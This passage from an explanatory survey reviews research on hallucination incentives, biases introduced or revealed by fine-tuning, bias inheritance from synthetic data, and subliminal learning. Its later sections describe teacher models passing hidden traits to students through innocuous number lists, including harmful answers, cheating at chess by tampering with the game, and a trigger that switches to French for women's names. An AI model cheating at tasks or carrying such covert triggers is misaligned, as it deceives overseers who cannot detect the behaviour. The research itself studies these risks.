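Stating the rule also didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Changing the wording of a test is therefore not enough if the model overestimates its chances of being right.

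### Objections to the argument

Vempala calls the original work "entirely theoretical", and the experiment with four models involved no training. The experiment shows which version of a system would score best under each rule, but not that developers' reliance on accuracy caused the models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to both missing knowledge and a reward for answering, but don't separate the two causes empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply is different for each.

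*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the incentive to guess is also weaker for open questions than for multiple choice. With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average. A random guess at a birthday averages less than 0.003, so guessing raises the score noticeably only if the model has some idea of the answer. The paper also distinguishes between using a test as a reward in training, which directly influences the model's parameters, and choosing finished models by their test scores, which has an effect only through developers' choices.

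Training experiments support the claim that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing. In *KARL*, reinforcement learning with such rewards made models more accurate on short factual questions, including those from datasets the models were not trained on. But the models stopped declining to answer and still hallucinated often.

The obvious correction, scoring a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, failed in the opposite way. Models began to abstain too much early in training and never recovered. This happened because the training compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard question, six of them wrong and two "I don't know". The average score is −0.75, so each "I don't know" is 0.75 above average, and training makes it more likely. In the *KARL* experiments, groups with errors and refusals but no correct answer had the most influence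 on how the models learned to abstain. Once a model refuses everything, all its answers score the same, so it can't learn from comparing them. A penalty for errors can help, but developers also need to control when they apply it.

Kalai and colleagues concede other limits. Users rarely tell an assistant how confident it should be before answering, so tests without a stated threshold are closer to ordinary use. The right penalty for an error also depends on the setting, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than an invented acronym. Their proof also doesn't distinguish a biography with one false detail from one that is false throughout, and counts both as errors.

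*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, argues that better accuracy alone will not solve hallucination. Some questions have no available answer, so a model of any size will sometimes need to abstain.

### When later training reduces errors

If raters and tests only rewarded confident guesses, each stage after SFT should make hallucination worse. The InstructGPT paper is often cited on both sides of this question. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the full training halved the rate at which the model added information that wasn't in the text, from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. But the version trained only with SFT had an even lower rate, so reinforcement learning seems to have undone part of the improvement. These results are little evidence about guesses from memory, since the prompt contained the facts the model needed.

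Better evidence comes from Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Becker and colleagues asked each version to write the same 500 biographies and describe WildHalu's 500 varied subjects. The second stage was DPO, and the third was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that software can check. The last two rows show models that Becker and colleagues trained from the same base model using only SFT on OpenAssistant answers. The averages per biography exclude refusals and are calculated from the published totals.

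| Version | Biographies refused | True claims in total | True (%) | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | True on WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 77.9 |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 78.5 |
| OpenAssistant, standard SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3 | 10.8 | 18.1 | 77.9 |
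| OpenAssistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 82.7 |

The share of true claims in biographies rose by 21 percentage points over the two later stages, but refusals rose from 9 to 229. Some of the improvement probably came from refusing to write about obscure people, as it did for Recall Rewrite with Qwen3-4B.

Refusals can't explain all of it, though. After DPO, the model wrote 191 fewer biographies than after SFT, yet made about 600 more true claims in total. DPO must therefore have led the model to state facts that the SFT version omitted. One possible reason is that the preferred answers came from a much larger model than the rejected ones, so they probably contained more facts. False claims per biography hardly changed at this stage, and only reinforcement learning noticeably reduced them.

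On WildHalu, the later stages barely changed the share of true claims, which dipped after DPO and ended 0.6 points above where it began. Recall Rewrite did better there without any preference data or reinforcement learning, although it produced fewer true claims in total than the final Olmo model. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether Recall Rewrite's benefits would add to those of the later stages.

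Alibaba's fully trained version of Qwen3-4B also did much better than a version trained with SFT alone. It refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies, and 60.5% of the claims in the rest were true, compared with 36.0% after standard SFT on OpenAssistant. It also made more true claims in total, 6,100 against 5,061. Alibaba hasn't released its training data or the model versions from between training stages, so outside researchers can't tell whether the gain came from better answers, the raters' preferences or reinforcement learning.

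## Whether instruction data creates biases or brings them out

OpinionGPT's views could have come from the Reddit answers it was fine-tuned on or from its base model, Llama 2. The source of most biases in fine-tuned models is similarly uncertain. If the instruction data created a bias, developers can prevent it by choosing better data, but that may not be enough if the bias was already latent in the base model.

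### Three tests from psychology

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions on three cognitive biases. For each bias, it uses treatment prompts, which contain something that sways people but shouldn't affect the answer, and control prompts, which leave it out.

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. In one control prompt, option A is a 20% chance of $4,000 and option B is a 25% chance of $3,000. On average, A is worth $800 and B $750. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, so A becomes an 80% chance of $4,000 and B a certain $3,000. A is still worth more on average, but many people now prefer B.

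In the decoy effect, adding an option that nobody should choose changes how people choose between two others. A control prompt offers one phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another for $350 with a rating of 60. The treatment prompt adds a third phone that costs more than the $350 one and has a lower rating. The third phone makes the $350 phone look better, so more people choose the $350 phone.

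Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose that all zint are thade and some thade are snaff. It doesn't follow that some zint are snaff, because the thade that are snaff may not be zint. Now suppose someone argues that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. This argument has the same form and is equally invalid, but people often accept it because the conclusion is true.

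For each bias, Itzhak and colleagues calculated

bias score = share of target answers (treatment) − share of target answers (control)

In the certainty and decoy tests, the target is the option that the treatment makes more tempting, such as the certain $3,000. A model that picks it in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the treatment had the opposite effect from the one it has on people.

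For belief bias, the target is the correct answer. The score for valid arguments measures how much more often a model accepts them when their conclusions are believable and about real things than when they are about invented things like zint. The score for invalid arguments measures how much more often it rejects them when the conclusion is unbelievable. Neither score counts arguments where belief and logic conflict, like the one about diamonds. A model could therefore score above zero just because it handles familiar words better than invented ones.

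The table compares Google's 11-billion-parameter base model T5 with Flan-T5, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. The decoy effect has two scores because the decoy can favour either the more expensive or the cheaper product.

| Bias | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Decoy, favouring the expensive product | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
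| Decoy, favouring the cheaper product | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Seven of the ten scores rose significantly after fine-tuning. The changes in T5's certainty score and Mistral's score for the cheaper product were too small to be significant. Flan-T5's score for the more expensive product clearly fell. The model chose that product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly make the choice more common. When the decoy was more expensive still, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead.

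A score near zero doesn't prove that a base model is unbiased, because a model that doesn't follow the question can't react to the treatment. In the decoy tests, GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a few unrelated examples before each question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the models the format. Most base models still had low scores, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the 0.29 of its instruction-tuned version. The examples didn't change Mistral's parameters, so they probably brought out a bias that the base model already had.

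### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the influence of the base model from that of the data in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They chose two models that fine-tuning had pushed in opposite directions, T5 and OLMo 7B, an earlier member of the Olmo family. On valid arguments, belief bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. The negative score means that the fine-tuned OLMo accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions less often than valid arguments about invented things.

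Fine-tuning may just have taught OLMo to answer "invalid" more often when the subject was familiar, so its negative score may have little to do with belief. Its score on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53, so it also rejected more invalid arguments when they were about real things.

Either the base models or the fine-tuning data could explain the difference between T5 and OLMo. T5's developers fine-tuned it on Flan's short language tasks, while OLMo's developers used Tulu 2, which contains conversations between users and assistants. The researchers therefore trained each base model separately on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added parameters.

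They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases: the certainty effect, belief bias on valid arguments, and 30 others from a collection of management decisions. In the test for anchoring, for example, a manager must decide how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In the treatment prompt, this decision comes after a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

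If the instruction data created the biases, T5 and OLMo should have developed similar ones when trained on the same data. The table shows the scores, averaged over three seeds, for the two biases that had moved in opposite directions.

| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu 2 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | −0.07 |
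| T5 | Tulu 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | 0.12 |

On belief bias, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above zero, regardless of the instruction data. The results for the certainty effect followed a similar pattern but varied more between seeds.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point. They grouped the points by base model, then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping separated them. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

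s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here, *a* is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Average silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
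| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. When the researchers used scores for 6,000 scenarios instead of one score per bias, both groupings were significant, but the base model still mattered more (0.066 against 0.034). They conclude that biases come mainly from pre-training and that instruction data adjusts them slightly.

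The base model had more influence than the instruction data, but its score of 0.104 is still low. Models from different base models were only about 12% further apart than models from the same one, compared with 4% for instruction data. Much of the variation therefore came from neither, and some of it came from chance in training. For example, the three OLMo models trained on Tulu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

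The training method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10 on belief bias, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5. This lighter training may have left more of the base model's pattern in place. As a check, they tested six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu 2 or ShareGPT. These models also grouped by base model. But Tulu 2 and ShareGPT both contain conversations, so their effects may differ less than those of Tulu 2 and Flan.

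T5 and OLMo differ in both architecture and pre-training text, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. It also doesn't show that the biases existed before fine-tuning. Both base models scored close to zero on belief bias, and the difference appeared only after fine-tuning. The models may have had opposite latent biases that the tests missed, or they may have learned different things from the same examples. In either case, fine-tuning made the bias appear and the base model largely determined its direction.

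### Women's share of OLMo's occupations

The developers of OLMo also published its pre-training data, so researchers can trace a social bias from the data to the finished assistant. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues did this for gender in 220 occupations in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024). They retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted how often words such as "she" or "him" appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

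They then collected more than three million texts about people in these jobs from three versions of OLMo and kept those that contained words for only one gender. The table shows women's share of these texts minus their share in the pre-training data, in percentage points.

| Occupations | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social sciences | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
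| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Healthcare support | −2.2 | +9.8 | +33.9 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average, all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model amplified its data's bias towards men, while women appeared more often in the output of both fine-tuned versions than in the pre-training data. The SFT data was the same Tulu 2 mixture, in which 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female. Most were still male, but Thaler and colleagues describe the mixture as more balanced than the pre-training data and suggest that this balance carried over to the model.

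DPO raised women's share further, even though both the preferred and the rejected answers contained more male words than female ones. The imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Because DPO trains on the contrast between the two, it can push a model towards women.

A higher share of women didn't always mean less bias. In architecture and engineering, the proportion of female words was 38 points from an even split in the base model, 1 point after SFT and 20 points after DPO. In healthcare support, the gap grew from 2 points in the base model to 25 after SFT and 37 after DPO. Fine-tuning raised women's share in nearly every field, but least in manual trades, so part of the old stereotype remained.

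Some of the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned versions may come from the wording of their prompts. The base model couldn't answer requests coherently, so it completed sentences such as "On a typical day, the engineer…", while the fine-tuned versions received requests to describe a specific person in the job. Both fine-tuned versions received the same requests, so the evidence that DPO added about 17 points is stronger than the evidence for what SFT did.

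### Assumptions about a user's expertise

A model may also treat users differently according to who they say they are. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences both in models' answers and in their internal activations, the vectors that a model computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The result, e, is a direction that represents expertise. The expertise score of a prompt with activation h is then

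E = h · e ÷ ‖e‖

Adding the direction e to a model's activations generally made its answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them simpler.

The researchers took 100 questions from each of 20 occupations and added a sentence about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They gave these prompts to base and instruction-tuned versions of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. Tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups mostly unchanged. This suggests that differences in the base models largely persisted. The evidence is weaker for race and gender because the researchers found no significant differences between those groups.

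Income had a clearer effect. The instruction-tuned models wrote simpler answers for users who said they had a low income, a gap that the researchers found only after tuning. Tuning also widened the gaps between adults and children and between graduates and people who had not attended college. A plausible explanation is that tuning taught the models to adapt to the user, which is useful when the user is a child but can also bring out an existing association between income and expertise. This explanation doesn't fit the larger Gemma model, whose expertise score was high for low-income users.

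Fuentes and Mueller also gave the instruction-tuned models 111 résumés for an IT job and varied the names to suggest different races and genders. Adding the expertise direction e to the smaller Gemma model's activations raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller claim in the main text that the internal scores did differ, but the results in their appendix show no significant differences. The hiring test shows that the expertise direction can influence decisions, but it gives little evidence of a hidden bias.

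### Passing an open test and failing a hidden one

In an open test of bias, researchers ask a model directly whether it agrees with a stereotype. In a hidden test, they give it a task that doesn't mention the stereotype and check whether its choices follow it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *Aligned but Blind*, testing the base version of Llama 3 70B and its fully trained assistant. In the open test, they asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the hidden test, they asked it to match the same words. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or good and bad qualities.

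An unbiased model should reject the stereotype every time in the open test and follow it half the time in the hidden one. In the open test, stereotyped responses fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the assistant, but in the hidden test they rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the assistant's training against racist answers takes effect only when the model represents a prompt as being about race. An explicit question makes the topic clear, but in a word-matching task "black" and "white" could just be colours. They checked this by examining activations in the smaller Llama 3 8B. In the word-matching task, the assistant version represented the two words mainly as colours, while the base version represented both meanings about equally. When they replaced the activations for these words with ones from a prompt about race, the assistant's stereotyped responses fell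 from 97.3% to 71.2%.

This could explain why a model passes one test and fails the other. Training on answers that reject racist statements teaches the model what to do when a prompt raises the subject of race, but it doesn't necessarily change the associations the model relies on when the subject doesn't come up.

The model's answers may not show racial bias at all if it interprets "black" as a colour, since many revolvers are black and English uses the word for bad things, as in "black mark". When the researchers stated that the words were colours, the assistant gave the supposedly biased answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model interpreted the words.

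*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that open bias declined as two small Llama 3.2 models went through more alignment training, and almost disappeared in the larger one, while hidden bias stayed about the same in both. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models showed less open bias but more hidden bias. Across the studies, training reduces open bias much more reliably than hidden bias, but results differ on whether it makes hidden bias worse.

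### Bias triggered by dialect

Dialect can be used to test for racial bias without mentioning race, which avoids the confusion between race and colour. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model reads a text in African American English or a text with the same meaning in Standard American English, and then describes the writer. Hofmann and colleagues found that models attributed more negative traits to writers of African American English. Larger models and training with human feedback didn't solve the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models gave comparatively positive descriptions when prompts mentioned African Americans openly.

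Preference training may add to dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and were about 4% less accurate on them. An assistant trained with such a reward model could learn to treat the dialect as a sign of a poor answer, even if no training example mentions race.

Kondapally and colleagues asked three fully trained models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with one version in African American English, and the models generally rated those versions worse. The gap was larger when the models saw both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants, although this didn't hold consistently for other versions of Llama. The researchers didn't test any base models, so their results show that the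 bias remains in finished assistants but not how fine-tuning changed it.

Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models show less bias once they recognise the subject. The results may differ from Hofmann and colleagues' because the prompts named different things. A dialect's name doesn't directly mention a group of people, so it may not trigger what the model learned from examples about race.

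Kondapally and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning a model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the Standard American English version. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side.

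## How bias passes from one model to the next

Kondapally and colleagues took the ratings for their corrective training data from the model itself. Developers more often use model-written data to teach general skills, and any bias in that data can pass from the model that wrote it (the teacher) to the model trained on it (the student). Sometimes a reader can see the bias, as when the teacher writes about engineers who are mostly men. But a student can also pick up a teacher's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them, even from lists of random numbers.

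### Mixing synthetic biographies with real ones

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied visible bias using one model as both teacher and student. They had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B write synthetic examples, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of these and real ones. They kept the total size of the mixture the same and made 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of it synthetic.

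The gender mixtures contained 3,600 short biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, with the profession as the answer. The prompts for the synthetic biographies introduced bias in several ways. Some described one person, while others made the model choose between two. Some stated the person's gender, alone or with age and culture, and others only implied it through a name such as João. One prompt described a young woman influenced by Arabic culture and an older man influenced by Chinese culture, both software engineers at the same company, and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". A neutral version did not indicate gender.

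The fine-tuned model got better at naming the profession in men's biographies and worse in women's, with every type of prompt and at every ratio. It recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but men's rose more. In a hiring test, the model chose among eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures. After fine-tuning, it chose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often, so training on biographies about gender also changed how it treated cultures.

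To test for cultural bias, the researchers had the model answer survey questions as someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, then mixed its answers with those of real people to create the fine-tuning data. With 10% or 20% synthetic data, the fine-tuned model generally got better at detecting spam, vulgar language and hate speech. But even a small share of synthetic data made it worse at recognising misogyny, homophobia and other prejudice. A model that has absorbed a stereotype may no longer recognise it as one. With 20% or 50% synthetic data, the model's stories about characters with Arabic names also contained more negative adjectives.

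The share of synthetic data is a poor guide to how biased that data is. In the hiring test, the neutral prompts produced the largest disparities, although they were not designed to add bias. Some of the harm may therefore come from replacing real people's data with the model's own text, whatever the prompt.

### Where the bias came from

Li and colleagues suggest three causes, each a mismatch between the synthetic data and reality. The model's survey answers differed from real people's, more so for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. The text generated from the neutral prompts featured more women than men in every profession except architecture. The model's internal vectors for synthetic text were mostly far from those for real text.

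The model's accuracy on women fell even though it was fine-tuned on extra biographies of female professors and software engineers. This is hard to explain by simple copying, because the extra biographies should have helped the model recognise women in these jobs. Li and colleagues think that fine-tuning strengthened an imbalance from pre-training, which would make this partly a latent bias.

In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 biographies with synthetic ones, and GPT-4o-mini changed in the opposite direction. After fine-tuning, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and it selected women more often. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's earlier training for fairness, which the synthetic data may have reinforced. Fine-tuning had also raised women's share of OLMo's occupations. Training on a model's own output can therefore strengthen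 a bias in either direction.

They tried three remedies, one for each suspected cause:

| Remedy | Change to the training | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adds a sentence before synthetic text to say that it may contain bias | Gender bias, classification, 50% synthetic data |
| Masking | Replaces words for groups with a placeholder | Cultural classification, open comparisons between groups, 5% synthetic data |
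| Alignment loss | Penalises differences between the model's vectors for real and synthetic text | Classification and salaries, 5% or 10% synthetic data |

None of these methods worked for every task and type of bias. The warning relies on the model's understanding of bias, which may be why it helped less with cultural bias. Masking removes the word "Arabic" but leaves subtler cues, which matter more as the share of synthetic data grows.

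The alignment loss adds this term to the usual SFT loss:

L_align = (average vector of real examples − average vector of synthetic examples)²

The penalty term compares only the averages of the real and synthetic data, so it can miss other differences. If real biographies describe both successes and failures while synthetic ones describe only middling careers, the averages could be equal and the penalty zero. This limitation may be one reason the method worked better for salaries than for hiring, which depends on finer distinctions.

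Removing bias from the teacher doesn't guarantee an unbiased student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods that reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues, such as gender when predicting a profession. Students often relied on these cues more than their teachers did. They kept more of the improvement when the two models were similar in size, and starting the student from the teacher's parameters also helped. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites research in which distillation changed social bias in ways that standard performance scores didn't show, so developers have to measure the student's bias separately.

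### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model fine-tuned on another model's output can acquire a preference that the output never mentions. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, to tell a model to love owls. The model then continued lists of random numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and software discarded every reply that contained anything other than such a list. When they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the remaining lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

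Researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version published in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time. Both groups trained on numbers, so the numbers must have differed in some way that depended on the teacher's preference.

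Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. The teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure computer code and gave harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists, but the student still began to give harmful answers. They also trained students on teachers' worked solutions to mathematics problems, using only solutions that were correct and harmless. The student of the harmful teacher again gave harmful answers, while students of other teachers did not.

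Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether another harmful habit, cheating at chess by tampering with the game, passes from teacher to student. Students trained on a cheating teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without the habit tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. The students learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

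One experiment comes closer to social bias. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names, even though the lists contained no names. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar transfer in models that process images, with students picking up a teacher's preferences for particular facial features.

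Skills can also pass through ordinary instruction data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated Alpaca instructions. A student model fine-tuned on 11,000 of these answers counted letters correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the original model and 26.6% for a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. When the researchers trained only the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%.

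### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the trait in their data. They read many examples, asked language models to classify them, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably detected it. The numbers had little effect on students based on a different model from the teacher's. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model, but not those based on Qwen 2.5. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

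A theorem in their paper offers an explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change d, and the matrix J describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, one training step changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

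d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if their outputs on these prompts don't differ, stays where it is.

A toy model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. Its output on number tasks is a + 2b, and its preference for owls is b. Training a teacher copy to prefer owls raises its b to 0.1, so its number output rises to 0.2. A student copy, also starting at zero, is trained only to match that output. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step raises a by 0.02 and b by 0.04, so its preference for owls also increases. If the student instead calculated its number output as a − 2b, its first step towards 0.2 would raise a by 0.02 but lower b by 0.04, reducing its preference for owls.

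The theorem covers only the first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will also move the student towards the teacher, and examines this in a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The theorem also doesn't show how strong the student's preference will become, or whether anyone would notice it.

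### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on how researchers fine-tune the student. LoRA adds two thin matrices for each large one and trains only these. Their width is called the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 parameters instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B at different ranks. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's favourite animal. For the last column, they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during fine-tuning.

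| Animal | Original model (%) | Rank 8 (%) | Best rank (%) | Rank 512 (%) | Best rank, no system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.3 | 10.9 | 21.4 (rank 64) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 (rank 8) | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 22.8 | 71.9 (rank 128) | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 20.8 | 50.4 (rank 32) | 10.3 | 12.9 |

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on small details of the prompt. The system prompt introduced the model as Qwen, and switching off the LoRA parameters at the word "Qwen" removed most of the preference for cats and eagles. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt raised the best result for wolves from 50.4% to 75.8%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA and an unreliable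 way for traits to spread.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training such as LoRA. They propose that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, much like the expertise direction that Fuentes and Mueller added, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The direction also helped predict which traits would pass. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model didn't change its favourite animal, and neither did training it on the corresponding numbers.

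However, transfer can occur without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report it in Pythia-160M, a small base model, after training all its parameters. They also found transfer between models with different starting points. Because most of these effects were small, they counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every comparable control student. The table gives the share of such students and their median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

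| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pre-training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The gains between unrelated models are real but usually small. Pythia-160M is very small by current standards, and longer training on the numbers made it worse at predicting ordinary text. These results show that transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but they don't show that transfer between unrelated large models matters in practice.

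### Accidental connections

The numbers could in principle carry meaning that researchers have missed. A model that prefers cats might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, August 2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the altered model as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken the transfer if the preference passes through meaningful associations, which noise would blur, but strengthen it if the preference passes through accidental connections between parameters, which noise would add to.

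Adding noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental connections play an important part. This would explain why a shared starting point helps so much, since two separately trained models are unlikely to have the same accidental connections. They acknowledge that they tried only one way of adding noise, on two fairly small models and about eight animals. They also acknowledge that the result doesn't prove such connections cause the effect in unaltered models. They trained with LoRA, so their results don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection.

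Hadley and Gultepe's results also complicate Blank and colleagues' explanation. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a direction to its activations, the student learned a similar direction, but when they used a system prompt instead, they couldn't reproduce the transfer with a single direction. Their Llama 3.1 8B students named a prompted teacher's favourite animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in the same model.

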